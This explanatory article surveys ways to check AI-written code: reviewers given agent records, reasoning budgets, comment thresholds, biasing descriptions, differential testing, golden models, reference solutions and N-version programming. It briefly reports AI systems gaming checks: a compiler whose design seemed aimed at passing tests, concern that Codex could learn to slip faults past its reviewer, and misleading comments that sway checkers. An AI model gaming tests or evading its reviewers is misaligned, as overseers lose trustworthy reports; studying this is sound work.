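Another option is to show the checker the writer model's record of its work. For a coding agent, this record includes the user's request, the agent's messages about its plans, the commands it ran and their output. Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, tested whether this record helps a separate reviewer. One of their examples uses cattrs, a Python library that converts plain data into typed objects. Programmers can register a "hook", a function that takes over the conversion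 for a particular type. The task was to add a partial conversion that keeps the valid fields and reports the others.

The writer model wrote in its notes that the new code would still call registered hooks. To test this, the reviewer registered a hook that always returns 999 and ran the new code on the input "1". The result was 1, so the new code had bypassed the hook. That output doesn't look wrong by itself, but the note had given the reviewer a specific assumption to test by running the code.

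Luo and colleagues had three coding agents attempt 113 tasks each, and GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed all 339 results. The list of known issues came from a model that compared each result with a stored solution to the task and wrote down the problems it saw. The reviewer could inspect the diff and the repository in every arrangement.

| What else the reviewer received | Average recall |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.0% |
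| The full record | 25.9% |
| Only the request and the agent's messages | 29.0% |
| The full record, with instructions to turn it into a list of questions first | 30.4% |

The full record was the least useful form. Reviewers opened only about a tenth of its text, much of which was command output and abandoned code. Turning the record into questions helped most with the problems that explained why an attempt had failed its task. Recall on those problems rose from 22.9% to 40.4%, though there were only 51 of them. The number of comments rose by less than a tenth on average, so the gain didn't come just from making more comments.

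This experiment can't show how much the notes contributed, because the reviewer with "nothing" also lacked the task description. Some of the improvement may come from knowing what the code was supposed to do. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the list of known issues, reviewed the code and matched its reviews to the list, so the list may leave out issues that model tends to overlook.

These results are consistent with the case for a fresh session, because the reviewer was in a separate session and received the record as evidence to examine rather than as its own earlier turn.

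### How long to let it think

Many models have a setting for how much they reason before they answer. Trębacz and colleagues varied this setting for GPT-5.1-Codex in their trial on known faults in OpenAI's own code. The model caught many of the serious faults with only a little reasoning, and more reasoning mostly reduced false alarms.

Recall was lower on code written by Codex than on code written by people, and it fell faster as the budget shrank. The same underlying model wrote and reviewed the Codex code, so shared blind spots could be responsible. The writer may also have already fixed the faults that were easy to find, leaving only harder ones. Luo and colleagues found a similar gap, which both explanations also fit. Without the record, GPT-5.6 Sol found 16–17% of the known issues in its own code and 24–28% of those in code by GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

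In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) chose faults that are harder to see. They took 90 patches that had passed a standard benchmark's tests, all for Django, a framework for building websites. Stricter tests and a later check of the labels classified 55 as wrong. Three Claude models reviewed each patch at three levels of effort. The models could read the issue and the repository, run commands and write their own tests.

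| Model | Effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | low | 37 | 2 | 4.4 cents |
| | medium | 26 | 2 | 9.5 cents |
| | high | 25 | 2 | 12.0 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | low | 36 | 2 | 2.3 cents |
| | medium | 33 | 3 | 2.7 cents |
| | high | 27 | 3 | 4.7 cents |
| Haiku 5.5 | low | 43 | 2 | 0.2 cents |
| | medium | 35 | 7 | 0.4 cents |
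| | high | 28 | 4 | 0.8 cents |

All three models caught more wrong patches at high effort than at low, although the difference for Sonnet narrowly missed the study's threshold for significance. Almost all of Opus's gain came between low and medium effort. That step cost 41 cents for each additional wrong patch caught, while the step from medium to high cost $2.30. The smaller models gained more from the last step, and Haiku at high effort did nearly as well as Opus at medium for about a twelfth of the price.

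At low effort, Opus answered without any thinking on 18 patches and approved all of them, including six wrong ones. An approval at low effort can therefore mean that Opus did hardly any checking.

OpenAI found that thinking mainly reduced false alarms, whereas Shen and colleagues found that it mainly increased the number of faults caught. The difference probably comes from the test material. An earlier reviewer had already found all the faults in OpenAI's material, so even a brief review had a good chance of finding them again. Shen and colleagues selected patches that passed ordinary tests, and Opus rejected so few correct ones that thinking could do little to reduce false alarms.

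Even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong patches, but some of those approvals may have been justified. The stricter tests come from the official fix, which can do more than the issue asked for, and a checker can hardly enforce requirements that the issue doesn't state. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, a model compared the issue with the failing test and classified the tested behaviour as not required. Without those patches, only 23 remain, too few to show clearly that effort helps.

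Checkers also use knowledge that isn't in the prompt. Given only the issue text and no internet access, Opus reproduced about two-thirds of the lines changed in the official fixes, not counting lines that appeared in the issue, presumably because it had seen the fixes in training. When its memory of the fix seemed to decide the verdict, it accepted 71% of wrong patches, compared with 46% otherwise. Harder patches may explain part of the difference, and another copy of Opus judged when memory had decided the verdict. Still, results from famous public projects may not carry over to a company's private code.

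### Which findings to ask for

A team must also tell the checker how serious and how certain a fault should be before the checker reports it. Teams can instruct OpenAI's reviewer to report only faults that are both severe and certain, everything it finds, or something in between. They can put this preference in a file in the repository, which the reviewer follows.

The formula that Trębacz and colleagues use for the value of a comment, *pS* − *V* − (1 − *p*)*F*, shows where to draw the line. The value is positive when *p*, the probability that the comment is right, is high enough:

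$$p > \frac{V + F}{S + F}$$

With the invented figures used earlier, a real defect wastes 60 minutes (*S*), looking into a comment takes 10 (*V*) and a false alarm wastes another 20 (*F*). The checker should then comment when the probability that the defect is real is more than 30/80, or 37.5%. If the defect would destroy data and waste 600 minutes, the threshold drops to 30/620, or about 5%. For a spelling mistake that would waste five minutes, the threshold is 30/25, or 120%. A probability can't exceed 100%, so the checker should not comment on the mistake even when it is sure.

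"Report only what breaks" and "report only what you are sure of" are therefore different instructions. A 10% chance of a ruinous fault deserves a comment, but a checker told to report only critical problems it is certain of would leave it out. Running code also helps here because the checker can attach a failing test. Looking into the comment might then take two minutes instead of ten, which lowers the threshold for reporting an ordinary defect from 37.5% to 27.5%. The failing test also makes the comment more likely to be right.

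The number of findings requested also matters. *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (2026) compares asking a model for its main concern with asking for a list of issues. Adding related code raised the score by 3.76 percentage points when the model wrote a list, but by only 1.16 when it named a single issue. A checker limited to one comment benefits less from context that reveals additional problems.

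The formula also shows why OpenAI uses different checkers for training and for its customers. During training, an automatic check scores the writer model's attempts. Nobody reads its individual warnings, so *V* is close to zero, and *F* is small because one unfair score among many does little harm. With *V* at 0 and *F* at 1, the threshold for an ordinary defect is under 2%, so the check should flag almost anything suspicious. It can also use extra information about the task, whereas a checker on a real project often has to infer what the developer wanted. Trębacz and colleagues warn that using one checker for both purposes can make it worse at both. People would ignore a reviewer that flagged so much, and a writer model trained to satisfy it might produce overcautious code.

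By October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company. It commented on 36% of those written entirely by Codex, and 46% of these comments led the author to change the code. On pull requests written by people, 53% of comments did. If the comments that led to changes were all right and the rest were all wrong, the average comment would be worth about 7 minutes on Codex's code and 12 on people's, using the invented time figures above.

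That assumption is doubtful, because an author may make a harmless change just to satisfy the reviewer, or may ignore a correct comment for lack of time. OpenAI also watches the two figures for signs that Codex is learning to get faults past its own reviewer, and considers the reviewer similarly effective on both kinds of code. But the figures cover only the comments that the reviewer made, so they would not include a fault that both writer and reviewer overlooked.

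### Asking for reasons and repairs

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) found that asking a checker to explain its verdict and propose a repair can make the verdict worse, even though both requests seem likely to encourage care. The study used more than 700 small Python tasks from three benchmarks, each task with a correct program and a faulty one. Five models had to decide, without running any code, whether a program met its written description. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, the second also asked for a reason, and the third asked for a reason and, if the answer was no, a corrected program.

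The table gives the results for HumanEval, one of the three benchmarks.

| Model | Correct programs rejected: verdict only | With reason | With reason and repair | Faulty programs accepted: verdict only | With reason and repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
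| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% | 17.1% | 6.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% | 6.7% | 4.9% |

With the simplest prompt, every model rejected at least a quarter of the correct programs. When asked for a reason and a repair, all five rejected more correct programs and accepted fewer faulty ones. With the longest prompt, GPT-4o wrongly approved four fewer programs and wrongly rejected 77 more. Asking only for a reason had mixed effects, with two models rejecting slightly fewer correct programs.

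Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations that models gave for rejecting correct code. In almost half, the model claimed there was a logic error, often without giving an input that would show it. In 14% the model invented a requirement, in 13% it alleged a mistake at a boundary, such as stopping one step too early, and in 12% it misread the description. The models seldom rejected correct code because of its style.

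The order of the verdict and the explanation probably matters. All the prompts asked for the verdict first, so the explanation came too late to inform it. The longer prompts told the model in advance that it would have to produce criticism, or a repair, if it answered no. The experiment therefore isn't evidence against letting a model reason before it decides. In Shen and colleagues' study, more thinking before the verdict did not make Opus reject more correct patches. Opus rejected only 2 of 35, but it was a much newer model, it could run code, and its prompt allowed it to fail a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters. Any of these differences could account for the lower rate.

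Jin and Chen also tried using the proposed repair as evidence. When a model rejected a program and offered a corrected one, they ran both on the benchmark's tests and on additional tests that GPT-4o had written from the description. Jin and Chen overturned the rejection if the two programs behaved alike, because the repair was then unnecessary, or if the original passed and the repair failed. If the original failed and the repair passed, the rejection stood. If both failed, the model got up to two more attempts.

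This procedure reduced wrong rejections on HumanEval from 54.8% to 16.3% on average across the five models, though most models accepted slightly more faulty programs. It uses tests that come with the benchmark and that the correct programs are known to pass, so the result is less impressive than it looks. A team that already has such tests needs a model's opinion less. Without them, the procedure depends on whether a model can write good tests from a description.

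### What descriptions and comments do to a verdict

A pull request usually comes with a title and a description, and the code itself contains comments. These can explain things that the code alone doesn't show, such as why a strange-looking line is there, but they can also hide a fault. For example, the Open Library loop kept only the last of four search categories. If a comment above it read "the last category takes priority", the missing categories would look intentional, and a checker that relied on the comment would have nothing to report. Such a comment could mislead by accident if it had been true of an older version of the code.

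Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, measured how much such surrounding text affects the detection of security faults. They showed eight models 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions and 435 harmless counterparts, changing only a sentence or phrase in the prompt. The table shows the change in recall, in percentage points, when alarming wording replaced reassuring wording.

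| Reassuring wording → alarming wording | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier scan called the code safe → called it vulnerable | +28.1 | −9.3 | +40.9 |
| Approving safe code avoids delays → missing a fault risks a breach | +13.6 | +21.5 | +35.0 |
| A senior security engineer wrote it → a new junior developer wrote it | −0.7 | −4.4 | +17.6 |

The alarming wording changed how readily the models flagged code, but didn't make them better at telling vulnerable code from harmless code. Whenever recall rose substantially, the share of harmless functions flagged rose by a similar amount. The warning about a breach raised GPT-5.2's recall by 21.5 points and its false alarm rate by 21.7 points.

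In the comparison about delays and breaches, mentioning the benefit of approving safe code lowered recall by an average of 25 points relative to a neutral request, while warning about a breach left recall almost unchanged. Reminding the checker not to hold up the team may therefore make it miss real problems, and a stern warning may not help it find more.

The setting probably exaggerates these effects. The models saw single functions, had no tools and could use at most ten words to explain their verdicts. In the tests of author descriptions, only about half of the functions they flagged were vulnerable. Half of all the functions were vulnerable, so random guessing would have done about as well. When a model can tell so little from the code, the surrounding text can influence its verdict more.

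The evidence on misleading code comments is mixed. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites one test on 100 samples in which such comments had no significant effect on leading models. In other work, models detected fewer real faults when descriptions or comments were deliberately deceptive. Removing claims that the checker can't verify appears to protect it better than telling it to distrust them.

But removing all the text would also remove the requirements and the notes that helped Luo and colleagues' reviewers. As a compromise, the checker can examine the code first, then use the writer's record to challenge its own assessment. In Luo and colleagues' test, this order gave an average recall of 27.1%, compared with 23.0% without the record and 30.4% when the record was first turned into questions. None of the records had been altered to mislead, so the test doesn't show whether reading the code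 first protects a checker from a false claim.

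## Checking code against a trusted reference

A team that already has a reference implementation can run it and the new code on the same inputs and compare the outputs, which testers call differential testing. The result depends on what the code does when it runs, so reassuring words in a pull request can't change it, though they can change a checker model's verdict. A checker model can still write the test program, choose the inputs and look for the cause of each difference, but the comparison doesn't depend on how well the model reads code.

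The method has a long history in testing compilers, the programs that translate source code into instructions a machine can run. As *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) explains, if two compilers translate the same program and the results behave differently, at least one compiler is wrong. This assumes the program has only one correct result.

### The procedure on a small example

Suppose a model has rewritten an old program that averages a list of sensor readings. The team must first choose a reference implementation, and the old program is the obvious choice. Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, recommends the same for large migrations, where the new system should behave as the old one did. If a model has only made the code faster, the reference can be a slow, simple version.

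Osmani suggests using random inputs or a sample of production traffic, meaning requests that real users have sent. Both programs then run on each input from the same starting state. If either uses the clock or random numbers, the test must hold those constant too, or the outputs can differ even when both programs are correct.

The team also has to decide which outputs count as equal. Computers store most decimal fractions only approximately, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A common rule accepts a new result *n* if it is close enough to the reference result *r*:

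$$|n - r| \le a + b\,|r|$$

Here *b* allows an error in proportion to the result, and *a* is a small fixed allowance for results near zero. In the example, the new program adds the readings from last to first, and the team sets *a* to 10⁻¹² and *b* to 10⁻⁹.

| Readings | Old program | New program | Equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30 | 20 | 20 | yes |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.20000000000000004 | 0.19999999999999998 | yes, within tolerance |
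| 0.1, 0.2, −0.3 | 1.85 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 9.25 × 10⁻¹⁸ | yes, but only because of *a* |
| 0, 4 | 2 | 4 | no |
| none | 0 | error | no |

The last step is to trace each difference to its cause. On the readings 0 and 4, the new program skipped the zero when it should have skipped only missing readings, which is a defect. The difference on the empty list may not be a defect, because an empty list has no average and an answer of 0 could make someone think the sensor had measured zero. If the team prefers the error, it can record the difference as approved, and the test will ignore it from then on. Osmani advises keeping a list of approved differences and removing irrelevant variation, such as whitespace, before comparing outputs.

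A tolerance that is too loose hides defects. If 999 readings are 20 and one is 0, the old program returns 19.98 and the new one returns 20. The difference is only 0.1%, so the new program would pass with a tolerance of 1%. The choice of inputs matters just as much, because random readings between 1 and 100 never include a zero, and the two programs would agree on all of them.

Harmless differences can outnumber those caused by bugs. *XLA from the Trenches* (2026) describes tests of XLA, a compiler for machine-learning programs, in which early runs produced far more false alarms than compiler bugs. Some random inputs were outside the range an operation accepts, such as negative numbers for a square root. Other false alarms came from leftover values in unused memory or from adding numbers in a different order. The engineers concluded that even a 5% false-alarm rate would make developers stop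 paying attention, and they put as much work into removing false alarms as into generating tests.

A difference between the two outputs also doesn't show which program is wrong. *Verifying AI-Written Code with Independent Checks* (2026) describes a parser that mangled nested lists, while an established library returned them intact. The definition of the file format, which specifies how a nested list should look, showed that the parser was wrong. The paper then demonstrates that changing the test to flatten the library's lists too makes the two outputs agree, even though both are wrong.

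### A compiler checked against GCC

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment at Anthropic in early 2026 in which sixteen Claude agents wrote a C compiler from scratch, without internet access. At first, each agent could pick a different failing test from existing test suites. After the compiler passed 99% of the tests, the agents moved on to whole programs and eventually to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. They got stuck on the kernel because compiling it is one enormous task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes.

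Carlini solved this by using GCC, a long-established C compiler, as the reference. The test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, chosen at random, and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the problem was not in the files Claude's compiler had compiled. If it failed, the test recompiled some of those files with GCC to narrow the search. If a single file causes the failure, halving the set of candidate files each round finds it among 1,000 files in about ten rounds. Because each agent had a different selection of files, they could work on different bugs at once.

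Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, so searching for a single bad file could not find them. To find these pairs, Carlini used delta debugging, which removes parts of a failing case until only those needed for the failure remain.

Two correct compilers rarely produce identical machine code, so the test required only that the finished kernel work. This avoids false alarms over harmless differences, but it can't detect slow code, or mistranslations in parts of the kernel that the test never runs. The compiler later built a working Linux kernel for three types of processor, at a cost of just under $20,000. But even with every optimisation on, it produced less efficient programs than GCC did with every optimisation off. It still relied on GCC for one early phase of starting Linux on x86 processors, and it could not compile some projects.

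Regehr, a compiler researcher, found more faults by testing Claude's compiler on random programs from YARPGen, a generator that works out the right answer for each program it produces. The compiler mistranslated many of them. Modular, a company that makes software for AI developers, reviewed the compiler and found design choices that seemed aimed at passing tests. It predicted that the compiler would not generalise well beyond its test suite. If a writer model can run a test without limit, passing that test is weaker evidence that its code works on other inputs. A team can allow for this by keeping some test inputs hidden from the writer.

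### A port that had to match byte for byte

The Ladybird project, which is building a web browser, set a stricter standard. *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Kling, 2026) describes moving part of the browser's JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. This part turns the scripts on a web page into bytecode, the compact instructions that the engine runs. Kling directed the coding agents Claude Code and Codex with hundreds of small prompts. They produced about 25,000 lines of code in two weeks, work that Kling says would have taken months by hand.

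The new version's output had to match the old version's byte for byte. The two matched on 52,898 tests from test262, a standard JavaScript test suite, and on 12,461 of Ladybird's own. Kling also browsed the web with both versions side by side and compared their output for every script they ran. This checked the new version on real pages, which supply inputs that nobody thought to put in a test. Ladybird (2026) reported the same month that the Rust version was on by default.

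Requiring exact equality leaves nothing to judgement, because any difference is a failure. But the new code must then copy details of the old code that don't matter to users. The Rust version copies the way the C++ version assigns registers, the slots that hold temporary values, and Kling concedes that a Rust programmer wouldn't normally write it this way. Compatibility was the top priority for this first pass, with correctness "a close second".

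Because of that ordering, if the C++ version handled some script wrongly, a faithful port would do the same and pass, while a port that fixed the bug would fail. Test262 only partly protects against this, because Kling counts regressions, and a test that both versions fail is not a regression. Kling's account is strong evidence that the two versions match. But it gives the final result without the number of errors the comparison caught along the way, so readers can't tell how many mistakes the models made or which check found them.

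### When the reference is one answer among many

The old program can serve as the reference for a port, which should preserve its behaviour, but not for the behaviour a bug fix is meant to change. The nearest substitute is someone else's fix for the same bug. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) compared model-written patches that had already passed the tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real GitHub issues, with the developers' own fixes. A tool called PatchDiff generated tests designed to make the two behave differently, and succeeded for 29.6% of the patches on average. Two general test generators, Pynguin and CoverUp, exposed no differences, so aiming the inputs at the change helped.

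Far fewer of these differences were clearly defects. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that PatchDiff flagged 260 of 877 patches, and that the developers' full set of tests had missed 215 of those. When people examined 77 of the flagged patches, they judged 22 incorrect and four correct, and could not decide about the other 51. In some cases, nobody had specified what should happen for the input. In others, the developers' fix had incidentally changed some behaviour that the model's patch had not.

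If a checker reported every such difference as a defect, its precision on those 77 patches would be between 29% and 95%, depending on the undecided cases. A difference from a stored solution is a good reason to look more closely, but it is much weaker evidence of a defect than a difference from a program whose behaviour the new code is supposed to keep.

### Golden models in hardware

Chip designers routinely check their work against a trusted reference. Engineers describe a circuit in a hardware language such as Verilog. Separately, verification engineers write a program, called the golden model, in a language such as Python or C++ to predict what the circuit should output. A test feeds the same signals to both and compares the results. Mistakes in chips can cost billions of dollars, and *ChipBench* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry survey that found one to five verification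 engineers for every design engineer.

Even with a trusted reference, a difference in output doesn't always indicate an error. Before a circuit has been reset, an output in Verilog may be "unknown", a value that Python and C++ don't have. Yu and colleagues therefore hold the reset signal on for the first 20 clock cycles and only then start comparing outputs.

Agreement between the circuit and the golden model is informative largely because different people interpreted the same specification. If a language model writes the golden model, the team needs to know how often such golden models are correct. Yu and colleagues measured this on 44 circuit modules for which they already had trusted Verilog. They had each language model write a golden model in Python from a written description, then compared it with the trusted circuit on more than 1,000 random inputs.

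Claude 4.5 Opus got 40% of the simple, self-contained modules right on its first attempt, and none of the modules that depended on others or came from real processors. The study's average for Claude, 13.33%, weights the three groups equally. Since 29 of the 44 modules were simple, Claude's success rate over all the modules was about a quarter. The language models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do considerably better.

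Claude also wrote correct Verilog for 37% of the simple modules. If a team had it write both the circuit and the golden model, and its successes at the two tasks were independent, both would be right for 15% of the modules. For another 22%, the circuit would be right and the golden model wrong, so the test would reject a good design. Both would be wrong for 38%. In most of those cases their outputs would probably differ, which would at least alert the team to a problem. But if Claude misread the specification in the same way twice, the outputs could match even though both were wrong.

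*Structured Testbench Generation for LLM-Driven HDL Design and Verification-Oriented Data Curation* (2026) calls such a software model a "silver reference" and uses it because it can be applied more widely, although it makes the test less reliable. The language model fills in only the circuit's behaviour, while fixed code handles the connections, the timing of inputs and the comparison. This gives the language model fewer chances to make mistakes, but it doesn't help if the language model has misunderstood what the circuit is for.

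Some tools have a language model write the reference ten times and go with the majority. Yu and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because even the best model produced a correct reference within ten attempts only about 20% of the time on average. Feedback worked better. When they showed DeepSeek V3.2 how its references differed from the trusted circuits and let it try again, about half of 100 samples eventually passed. But a team designing a new circuit has no trusted version to compare against.

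### Giving the checker a reference solution

Sometimes the reference is a solution for the checker model to read rather than a program to run. The model uses this solution, which is known to be correct, to decide whether a new one is also correct. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) measured how much this helps on questions in mathematics, reasoning, business and finance. They had people mark 1,200 answers by language models, then used models as judges.

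Their measure was Cohen's kappa, which corrects the rate of agreement between judge and people for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *pₒ* is the observed rate of agreement and *pₑ* is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In one test, GPT-4o had to pick the correct answer from a pair. The table separates the questions GPT-4o could answer correctly itself from those it got wrong.

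| Reference in the prompt | Questions GPT-4o answered correctly | Questions GPT-4o answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o's own answer | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| A person's correct answer | 0.86 | 0.80 |

A judge that writes its own reference does well on questions it can answer correctly and badly on those it can't. On the questions GPT-4o got wrong, using its own answer as the reference may have made its judgements worse, though the sample is too small to be sure. Giving it a correct answer from another source almost removed the gap between these questions and the ones it got right. When marking single answers, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with people more often with a human reference (0.63) than GPT-4o did with its own (0.52).

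Reference answers written by GPT-4o worked about as well as human ones after people had confirmed that they were right. A wrong reference was worse than none. When Krumdick and colleagues altered correct references to contain an error, agreement on questions GPT-4o could answer fell from 0.46 without a reference to 0.21 with a wrong one. An irrelevant reference, taken from another question, did no harm. The researchers also found that 15 of the 40 reference answers they examined in MT-Bench, a popular benchmark, were wrong or inconsistent.

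These questions had one right answer, while most programming tasks have many acceptable solutions. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) suggests that this difference matters a great deal. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's success rates on good and bad items. On factual questions with one answer, a judge given the reference answer scored 0.919, compared with 0.645 for a judge given no extra material. On summaries of news articles, a judge given the article scored 0.769, but adding a reference summary lowered its score to about 0.62 because it began to reject correct sentences that did not match the reference.

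*From Code to Courtroom* (2025), a survey of language-model judges in software, cites earlier work in which reference code did not generally improve evaluation. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (2025), Shi, Wei and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge 115 patches for bugs at Google. All the patches had passed a test that reproduced the bug, but people considered only 44 of them valid. When the prompt included the developers' own fix, Gemini's agreement with the human judgments was only 0.39, measured by kappa. It accepted about 37 of the 44 valid patches and about 29 of the 71 invalid ones.

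The researchers then turned the fix into a list of requirements. With lists written by Gemini, kappa was 0.38, and Gemini accepted only 66% of the valid patches. Too many requirements described the developers' particular solution or went beyond what was needed to fix the bug. After people corrected the lists, kappa rose to 0.57 and Gemini accepted 93% of the valid patches. The comparison favours the corrected lists, because the people who labelled the patches used them too. Shi and colleagues also didn't test checking without a reference, so their results can't show whether the developers' fix was better than no reference.

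A checker can also use the reference to decide what to investigate. *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) turns the issue and the reference patch into a few questions, such as where the fix must take effect and what else it could break. Agents then search the repository for the answers without running the code. In one case, a correct patch for the plotting library matplotlib wrote a condition inline where the developers had used a helper variable. A text-similarity measure scored it 0.468, but Dockerless scored it 0.996 after confirming that the patch set the right colour on both axes.

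On patches for SWE-bench issues, the questions raised Dockerless's AUROC from 0.783 to 0.810. At that level, it would still rate a failing patch above a working one in about one pair in five, even with access to the reference patch. This is much less reliable than running both versions on an input and comparing the outputs.

Checkers tend to trust whatever reference they receive. In *Judges Follow the Reference*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in a task close to code review, in which models judge the values that an agent passes to a tool. When the prompt cut off the source of the correct value but left a wrong value visible, the AUROC of four judges fell from at least 0.92 to between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. In another test, they added text containing the wrong value that the agent had proposed. Three of the four judges then accepted between 28 and 49 of 59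 wrong values, while the largest judge accepted two.

To fix this, they had a separate model read the full record, without seeing the agent's proposal, and write down what the value should be. With that reference, the AUROC in the first test rose to at least 0.98. The same precaution makes sense for code, because a model that sees the writer's patch before it writes a reference solution may copy the patch's mistake.

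*Cliff* (2026), a method for training models to reason, uses only reference solutions that an automatic verifier has confirmed, because wrong ones made its judge less accurate. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), a false solution led models to give some correct exam answers almost no marks, but the models still ranked the answers much as people did. For Gemini, the correlation with human rankings fell only from 0.845 to 0.744. A wrong reference may therefore do less harm when a checker picks the best of several patches than when it decides whether to accept a single patch.

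### Old bugs, untested inputs and new features

Even the most trusted programs, such as compilers, contain errors. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, spent three years testing compilers with random programs and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning. More recently, *GapForge* (2026) reports eight new crashes and four silent mistranslations in GCC and LLVM, two of the most widely used compiler systems. It found them partly by compiling each program at several levels of optimisation and comparing the results, which can reveal a compiler's errors without a second compiler.

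When the reference has a bug, a team that treats every difference as a defect in the new code will copy the bug into the new code. Copying it is sometimes right, because other software may depend on the old behaviour. But somebody should make that choice knowingly, and an agent told only to eliminate the differences will not raise the question.

Agreement also covers only the inputs the team tried. If two programs differ on a share *q* of inputs, the chance that *n* random inputs reveal no difference is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which is below 5% when *q* is more than about 3/*n*. After 1,000 random inputs without a difference, a team can therefore be 95% confident that the programs differ on less than 0.3% of such inputs. A program that handles a million requests a day could still return up to 3,000 wrong results. The calculation applies only to the kind of inputs the team sampled, so it does not cover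 the zero reading that a generator never produces.

A new feature has no counterpart in the old program, so the Claude Code team uses other tests alongside differential ones. Osmani puts end-to-end tests first. These go through a task as a user would, such as adding an item to a cart and paying for it, and are hard to pass unless the whole feature works. Property tests generate thousands of inputs and check a statement that should always hold, for example that encoding a file and then decoding it returns the original. Someone still has to say what should happen in both kinds of test, but that can be a single sentence about the feature instead of a second program that already has it.

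## Checking code when no trusted reference exists

Most new code has no older program to run beside it, and often nobody knows the right output in advance. An engineer writes a program to compute the stresses in a new bridge because nobody knows them yet. In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called such programs non-testable, because people write them "to determine the answer in the first place". In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015), Barr, Harman and colleagues use the name "test oracle problem" for the difficulty of telling right behaviour from wrong for a given input. They write that researchers had worked for nearly four decades on generating test inputs, but much less on deciding whether the outputs are correct. Language models widen this gap, because a model can write a script that produces a million inputs in a minute, but the tester still needs a way to tell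 whether each output is correct.

Barr and colleagues describe an ideal oracle, the "ground truth", which always gives the right verdict but which nobody can know except in trivial cases. Real oracles are substitutes for it. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. A tool that only checks for crashes is close to complete, because correct programs rarely crash, but far from sound, because most programs that give wrong answers don't crash either. For example, the Open Library loop silently dropped three of its four categories.

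### Several versions and a vote

One early substitute was the pseudo-oracle, a second program that somebody else writes for the same task. As with two compilers, a difference in their outputs usually means that at least one is wrong, without showing which. N-version programming extends the idea to more programs. Separate teams write versions from one specification, and the system runs them all on every input and uses the answer that most of them give. The cost long limited this to safety-critical systems. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions cheap and people have started experimenting with N-version programming again.

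How much a vote helps depends on whether the versions fail independently. Suppose each of three versions is wrong on one input in 1,000. If their failures are unrelated, any given pair fails together on one input in a million. There are three pairs, so the majority is wrong on about three inputs in a million. But if all three versions contain the same mistake, the majority is wrong on one input in 1,000, as often as a single version, and because the versions agree, the vote doesn't reveal the error. When several separately written programs fail on the same input, engineers call it a common-mode failure.

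Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification, for a simplified anti-missile system that decides from radar points whether to launch an interceptor. Every program had to pass 200 random tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million more. Six never failed, and the rest were each right on more than 99% of inputs.

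If version *i* fails on a share *pᵢ* of inputs and the failures are independent, the chance that two or more versions fail on the same input is

$$P = 1 - \prod_i (1-p_i) - \sum_i p_i \prod_{j \neq i}(1-p_j)$$

The two terms after the 1 are the chance that no version fails and the chance that exactly one does. Over a million inputs, the formula gives about 127 coincident failures, according to Shape of Code. The students' programs had 1,255, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when the computer rounds. Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the result, and the two researchers answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics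 had misdescribed their work.

### The same experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with language models as the programmers. They gave the old specification to 23 models in five coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, and asked each model for one version each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed 200 random tests. Most of the others did not produce the required program. The researchers then ran the 48 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a reference program. They needed the reference to measure the failures, but a team relying on the vote would not have one.

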